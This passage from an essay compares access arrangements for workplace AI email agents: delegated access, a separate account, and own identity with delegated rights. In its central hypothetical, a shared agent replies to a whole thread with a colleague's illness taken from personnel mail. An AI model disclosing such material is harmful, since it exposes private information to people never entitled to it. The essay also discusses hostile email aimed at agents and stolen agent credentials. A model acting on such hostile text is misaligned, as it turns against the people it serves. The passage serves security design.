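If an agent had its own account, the employer would be responsible for the agent's acts. The account wouldn't make the agent a legal person, just as it wouldn't have made Air Canada's chatbot one. The employer would probably find it harder to blame a particular employee, because the log would record that the agent sent a message, but not necessarily who asked it to.

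### An agent copied into several teams' threads

Suppose Ana's company gives a project agent its own mailbox. Over three months, the sales team copies it on 120 messages, the lawyers on 80 and the personnel department on 40. Ana works in sales, and the lawyers also sent her 20 of their messages. Her colleague Tom has seen only the 120 from sales.

In a thread with Tom, Ana asks the agent why the Lisbon deal has stalled. The agent finds in the personnel messages that the lead negotiator is on sick leave, and why. It replies to everyone in the thread with a clear and accurate account of the negotiator's illness.

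The mail service had no reason to intervene. Someone in personnel had properly sent the agent those messages, and the agent may write to Ana and Tom. The difficulty is that the agent's rights differ from those of the people reading its answer:

| What the agent may draw on | Messages | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in its mailbox | 240 | Ana and Tom learn about the illness |
| Only what Ana has seen | 140 | Tom learns something from the 20 legal messages |
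| Only what both have seen | 120 | The agent may not be able to answer |

If M is the material the agent holds and V(r) is what a reader r may see, the agent can safely use only what every reader in the thread may see:

**A = M ∩ V(r₁) ∩ V(r₂) ∩ … ∩ V(rₙ)**

The agent can safely draw on less information as more people join the thread. If a client who has received 15 of the sales messages is also included, the agent can safely use only those 15.

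The middle row of the table also shows that delegated access limits what an agent can read, but not who reads its reply. An agent with Ana's delegated access would never have found the personnel messages, but it could still have shown Tom something from the lawyers. An assistant that answers Ana privately avoids this, because she can decide what to pass on.

One safeguard is to remove unsuitable material before it reaches the model. Microsoft's sales agent, for instance, doesn't receive details of unrelated deals when it replies to a customer. This is much more reliable than instructing the model not to reveal such material, because the model can't reveal details it hasn't received.

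Not every agent has such a filter. Microsoft says its own agents "attempt to enforce access checks at runtime", but it doesn't control how other companies' agents behave. It gives those agents information such as a document's sensitivity label, and lets administrators block agents that don't support its controls.

Filtering email is also harder than filtering files. A shared file has a list of people who may open it, and software can compare that list with the people in a thread. An email has no such list, only copies in mailboxes. Tom may be entitled to know something that nobody sent him, or may have received a message by mistake. Once the agent saves a summary of the personnel thread to its memory, the summary may no longer show where the information came from.

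Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because an agent can combine information from several sources. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should judge the combined information. One message might mention that the negotiator is away until March, and another that the company has booked visits to a clinic. Tom might be allowed to read both even though nobody meant him to connect them.

### How the arrangements compare

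The table compares delegated access, a separate account for the agent, and a third arrangement in which the agent has its own identity but uses Ana's rights, as in Microsoft's on-behalf-of exchange for agents.

| | Delegated access, no separate identity | Own account | Own identity, delegated rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | What the scopes cover and Ana may open | What people share with the agent and what its groups allow | Same as delegated access |
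| Build-up over time | Follows Ana's rights up and down | Grows with each share until someone removes it | Follows Ana's rights up and down |
| Leakage between users | Low, if each user's memory is separate | High, unless software filters each answer | Low, if each user's memory is separate |
| What the log shows | Ana, and perhaps the application | The agent, but not always who asked | Ana and the agent |
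| Ending the access | Ana or an administrator disconnects it | An administrator disables it for everyone | Ana disconnects it, or an administrator disables the agent |
| Who can send it hostile text | Anyone who can email Ana | Anyone who can email the agent or reach a thread it receives | Anyone who can email Ana |

The row on hostile mail needs explaining. An agent with its own address gives strangers a new target, and if it replies to them, they can use its answers to adjust their attacks. But the company can set the agent's mailbox to refuse outside mail, which Ana can't do without losing touch with her customers. A successful attack would expose material from several teams, but not the rest of anyone's mailbox.

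Ending access can be harder than it looks in the table. When Ana leaves, her delegated assistants lose their access with her account, but a shared agent keeps running, so someone has to remain in charge of it. Microsoft lets an organisation name a *sponsor* who is accountable for an agent. In tests by the security firm Compass Security, though, the only technical control sponsors had over the agent was the ability to add more sponsors. A company should make sure its sponsors know who can switch the agent off.

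Agents made from one Microsoft blueprint also share its credential. As Compass Security points out, someone who stole it might be able to act as any of them, and the logs would show the wrong agent. Delegated permissions limit the damage, because the thief couldn't get into Ana's mailbox without a token for her as well. Permissions that an administrator has given directly to the agents lack this protection.

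An agent's permissions can be extensive. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, and Microsoft's system blocked only 97. Some of the permissions it allowed had much the same effect as ones it blocked. An agent also inherits permissions that don't appear in its own directory entry, so an administrator who checks only that entry could underestimate what the agent can do.

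### Which tasks suit which arrangement?

The best argument for delegated access is that it keeps the agent's permissions the same as its user's. Nobody has to maintain a separate list of what Ana's assistant may read, and she can't use it to see the personnel department's mail. This suits work she would otherwise do herself with her own material, such as summarising her inbox, drafting replies and preparing for meetings.

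The best argument for giving an agent its own account is that it starts with access to almost nothing. Its access can therefore be narrower than delegated access, though it may build up over time. No ordinary mail scope covers only the 60 messages Ana needs summarised, but she could set up a rule that forwards messages about the Lisbon project to the agent's address. If 60 arrived each week, the agent's mailbox would hold 3,120 after a year, about 8% of the 39,500 that an assistant with Mail.Read could open today. If the company deleted messages from that mailbox after 30 days, it would hold about 260.

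Ana would have to design the rule, and it would sometimes forward the wrong message or miss an important one. That effort and those mistakes are acceptable when the mail is predictable, as in processing invoices, answering a support address or keeping a project's schedule. These jobs belong to a team and should continue when one member leaves. They also suit a shared agent because the people who use it generally have the same right to see the material. A single agent for sales, legal and personnel would need a filter on every answer, so three separate agents would usually be safer.

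For personal work, giving the agent its own identity as well as delegated rights is better than delegation alone. The investigator can see which agent deleted the contract, and an administrator can suspend that agent without locking Ana out of her mailbox. A separate identity doesn't reduce what the agent can read or make it less likely to obey a hostile email, and it adds some administrative work for the company. For a large employer with hundreds of agents, that work seems small compared with the difficulty of investigating a deletion when only Ana's name is in the log.

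Some jobs need both kinds of access. A project agent might have its own account for the team's shared schedule, but need Ana's calendar to see when she is free. It could ask her for delegated permission to see only her busy times, use it for that one request and tell the team which hours are open. If it needed to explain why she was unavailable, it should ask her privately first, because the explanation would share details from her calendar with the whole team.
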